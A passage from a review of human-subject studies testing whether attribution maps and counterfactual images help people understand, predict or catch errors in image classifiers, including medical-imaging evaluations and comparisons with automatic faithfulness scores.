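Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, taught people to imitate a classifier. Participants studied five images with the classifier's predictions and, in most groups, attribution maps. They then predicted its output for seven new images without maps, and repeated this cycle twice more. Hiding the maps during the test matters, because a map could otherwise give away the prediction. The score compares people who trained with maps and people who trained without them:

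$$\text{Utility} = \frac{\text{accuracy after training with maps}}{\text{accuracy after training without maps}}$$

Of the 1,150 people the study recruited, 723 passed the screening. One task used a husky-versus-wolf classifier that relied on the background. Another used two plant families whose leaves a layperson can't tell apart by shape. The third used kit foxes and red foxes, which an ImageNet classifier often confuses. The table shows utility over the three sessions, where 1 means no benefit.

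| Map shown in training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| IG | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Map made without the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

In the last session, accuracy on huskies and wolves was 84.1% with Grad-CAM and 62.9% without maps. Occlusion and SmoothGrad also helped significantly on this task. On leaves, only the raw gradient, SmoothGrad and IG helped significantly. No map helped with foxes.

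Comparing SmoothGrad with the raw gradient is the closest thing to a test of the effect of noise, since both explain the same classifier. SmoothGrad did better on huskies, equally well on leaves and worse on foxes, though on foxes no map gave results significantly different from training without maps. The two methods also differ in what they describe, because SmoothGrad averages the classifier's behaviour over noisy copies of the image. The best map may also depend on the size of the evidence. A coarse map shows large areas such as snow well, but leaf veins and margins are fine details.

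Colin and colleagues suggest that maps fail on foxes because they show where the evidence is but not what it is. A reader who sees a highlighted ear can't tell whether the classifier responds to its pointed tip or its broad base. In support, they found that maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike. But the study had only three tasks, which also differ in many other ways. If the explanation is right, removing speckle won't help with such classes, but a counterfactual image might, because it shows what would have to change in the image to alter the classifier's output.

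### Spotting the classifier's mistakes

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 laypeople whether a classifier had labelled a photograph correctly. Everyone saw the label and the classifier's confidence. Some also saw a Grad-CAM map, a mask from extremal perturbation (the fixed-area search described earlier) or the three most similar training photographs of the predicted class. Another group saw a map that an object detector produced without using the classifier. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

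| Shown besides the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Object detector's map | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three similar photographs | 76.1 | 57.2 |

On ImageNet, the similar photographs helped most, and the object detector's map did about as well as Grad-CAM. So a clean outline of the object seems to have helped about as much as an explanation of the classifier. But in Colin and colleagues' experiment, a map made without the classifier gave no clear benefit. Perhaps looking harder at the object helps people spot a wrong label but doesn't help them predict a classifier.

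The image set was deliberately difficult. The classifier had mislabelled two-thirds of the images, half of them because of adversarial changes, so a person who rejected every label would score about 67%. Nguyen and colleagues also reweighted the results for unaltered photographs to match how often easy and hard cases occur. On ImageNet, accepting or rejecting labels by a simple confidence threshold was then correct 80.8% of the time, and people who saw only the confidence score were correct 84.8% of the time. All three kinds of heatmap, including the object detector's, added roughly another two to four points. On dog breeds, only people who saw the similar photographs did better than the threshold, scoring 82.9% compared with 81.1%.

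Nguyen and colleagues had planned to include the raw gradient, IG and SHAP, but dropped them after a pilot study because the maps were too noisy to be useful. The final experiment therefore compared clean maps with each other and can't show how much speckle reduces a map's usefulness. In a small follow-up with 11 machine-learning researchers, similar photographs also did better than Grad-CAM, by 76.7% to 68.0%.

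People may also believe a map too readily. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies with 50 participants each. When participants saw one prediction for a bird photograph with its Grad-CAM map, they accepted 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones.

In the main task, participants saw maps for four unnamed candidate species and tried to choose the correct one. They were right 71.2% of the time when the classifier was right, but only 26.4% of the time when it was wrong, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Yet even when the classifier was wrong, 53.6% could tell from the maps which species it had chosen.

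Participants still valued explanations. On average, they wanted a classifier without explanations to be 6.2% more accurate before they would prefer it for low-risk uses, and 10.9% more accurate for high-risk ones. They rated their own understanding at 3.8 out of 5 after the task and lowered this to 3.5 when they learned how they had done.

### Finding a planted bias

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks to rely on irrelevant cues, such as a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They then asked 200 people how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They warned only half of the participants about possible false cues.

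The median rating for a biased classifier was 4 with no explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps, whether or not participants received a warning. SmoothGrad made people more cautious, but they did not clearly reject the classifier. Only a method that tests named concepts, such as "stripes", led warned participants to reject it, with a median rating of 2.

The maps themselves could mislead. Adebayo and colleagues compared SmoothGrad maps of tagged dog photographs with an ideal map that marks only the tag. The structural similarity was 0.76 for a network that relied on the tag and 0.73 for one that ignored it, so a careful reader could easily have misidentified which network relied on the tag.

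The study's measure has a weakness, because recommending a classifier depends on more than understanding it. In pilot tests for a later study, participants called a classifier fit for use even when they knew it was biased. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also disputes the general conclusion. Under the score it proposes, some explanation methods may reveal unknown cues. The score can show that a map contains the information, but a person still has to notice it.

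The later study, *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022), is the most direct test of generated images. The researchers invented two species of cartoon animal, made of blocks, that differ in the position of their legs. They also correlated colour and block shape with species so that a classifier would learn to use them. Participants judged whether each of five attributes mattered to the classifier.

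One group saw counterfactual images made by an invertible network, which can turn its internal features back into an image exactly. Another group saw a grid of 50 ordinary images sorted by the classifier's output. The table shows the percentage of correct answers among the 133 people in these groups whose responses passed the checks.

| Attribute | Does the classifier rely on it? | Image grid | Counterfactual images |
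|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | Yes | 85.9 | 100.0 |
| Colour | Yes | 59.2 | 82.3 |
| Block shape | Yes | 93.0 | 90.3 |
| Background | No | 95.8 | 79.0 |
| Posture | No | 70.4 | 71.0 |
| All five | | 80.8 | 84.5 |

The overall difference was not significant. Counterfactuals helped people find the hidden colour bias, but they also made the background look relevant. A separate network measured how much each attribute changed in the counterfactuals. The background changed by 0.045, compared with 0.440 for colour and 0.662 for leg position. Even so, 21 participants noticed the background change, and 12 of them concluded that the background mattered.

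This is the problem of accompanying changes in counterfactual images, as it affects people. Reconstruction error can't explain it, because the network could reproduce every image exactly. A difference map might reduce the problem by showing that the background changed less than the legs, or worsen it by drawing attention to a change that many people otherwise missed. The study doesn't settle this, because participants saw only the images.

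A third group saw automatically discovered concepts, shown as highlighted regions in example images, and answered about 32% of the questions correctly, below the 50% expected from guessing. Some participants could not tell whether a highlighted animal meant that its colour, shape or rotation mattered. Even clean, region-like attribution maps have the same ambiguity.

### Newer studies of smoothed maps and generated images

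Studies from 2025 and 2026 add evidence about smoothed maps and medical readers, but much of it measures opinions. In Bhusal and colleagues' survey, 58% of the graduate students chose the map from the adversarially trained network with smoothing as the most comprehensible, and 15% chose the map from the standard network. The students rated these maps an average of 3.33 and 2.08 out of 5 on whether they gave enough information to understand the decision. Several described the standard maps as too noisy. The students clearly preferred the cleaner maps, but no question tested what they had learned, and the maps explained different networks.

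Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Trust or confidence rose in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it directly, and diagnosis improved in 23 of 34. Only six studies directly tested safety, for example by including wrong predictions, and two of these found a benefit. The reviewers rated only eight of the 51 studies at low risk of bias.

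One of those eight tested SmoothGrad with 35 neurosurgeons, who each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and SmoothGrad maps. Nearly all of the gain came from the prediction, and the further gain from the maps was not significant. In another of the eight, 45 emergency physicians did not change their diagnoses after seeing AI predictions with Grad-CAM maps. A study of 27 ophthalmologists found that how well they thought they understood often differed from their measured comprehension, which is a reason to distrust self-ratings.

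*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports that Grad-CAM raised radiologists' accuracy from 96.7% to 99.9%, but this result is weaker than it looks. The study tested only three radiologists, who read every scan first without the map and then with it, so some of the gain could have come from the second look.

*An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* uses a more informative comparison. Six ophthalmologists graded retinal photographs unaided, with the AI's prediction, and with up to 12 boxes around the regions that contributed most. Comparing the last two conditions separates the effect of the boxes from that of the prediction. However, three of the six were also authors, and the network was designed to collect its evidence from small regions, so the result may not carry over to maps of ordinary classifiers.

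The best evidence for generated images in the review is an experiment with 118 non-experts, in which counterfactual images from a GAN did significantly better than LIME and layer-wise relevance propagation on understanding, trust and satisfaction. The experiment compared heatmaps with a different form of explanation, a second image, so it doesn't show that a generator improves heatmaps.

Work on diffusion models has mostly not tested whether people understand the classifier better. In *Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification* (2026), six radiologists judged 100 generated mammograms for realism, which doesn't show whether they understood the classifier. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) leaves to future work whether clinicians find its images useful. *DEXTER* (2025), which uses a diffusion model to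 illustrate what a classifier responds to, asked 100 online workers to rate written reports about a planted gender bias, so they didn't have to find the bias themselves.

Other recent studies measure performance separately from preference. *MorphoSHAP* (2026), a method that scores regions, reveals the same proportion of the image for every method it compares, so a map can't score better just by revealing more. It separately asks participants which heatmap they prefer. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) asked 200 people to identify the object a heatmap referred to before they were told the answer. This tests whether a map is readable, but a readable map can still be wrong about the classifier.

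### How well automatic scores predict human performance

Automatic scores for attribution maps have been poor predictors of how well people perform with them. Nguyen and colleagues correlated three localisation measures with the accuracy of people's decisions. The correlations were between 0.15 and 0.22 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, and between −0.12 and 0.07 for Grad-CAM on dog images and for extremal perturbation on both datasets. In HIVE, Kim and colleagues found almost no correlation between the localisation quality of Grad-CAM maps and people's confidence in the predictions.

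These correlations probably understate the link somewhat. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, an average of only about two people viewed each image with its map, so chance strongly affected the accuracy for each image.

Colin and colleagues also measured faithfulness with the deletion score, which had a weak and possibly negative relation to utility across their methods and tasks. In the husky and leaf tasks, some of the methods with the best deletion scores helped people least. A faithful map can still be too intricate for a person to learn from.

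They measured intricacy by how well a map compresses as a JPEG. Speckle compresses badly, so this is also a rough measure of noise. Simpler maps were clearly more useful in the husky and wolf task, but the pattern was inconclusive for leaves, and no map helped with foxes. Visual clarity therefore predicted understanding in one task out of three, and since only six methods were compared, the simplest maps may have been more useful there for other reasons.

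A direct test of noise would use one classifier and one attribution method, and vary only the speckle in the maps that participants study. A test of the generator would compare occlusion with grey patches to occlusion with generated in-fills on the same grid, or a generated path to a straight line from the same noise image. Colin and colleagues put the cost of testing one method on one task at about \$50, so comparing two kinds of map on all three of their tasks would cost roughly \$300.
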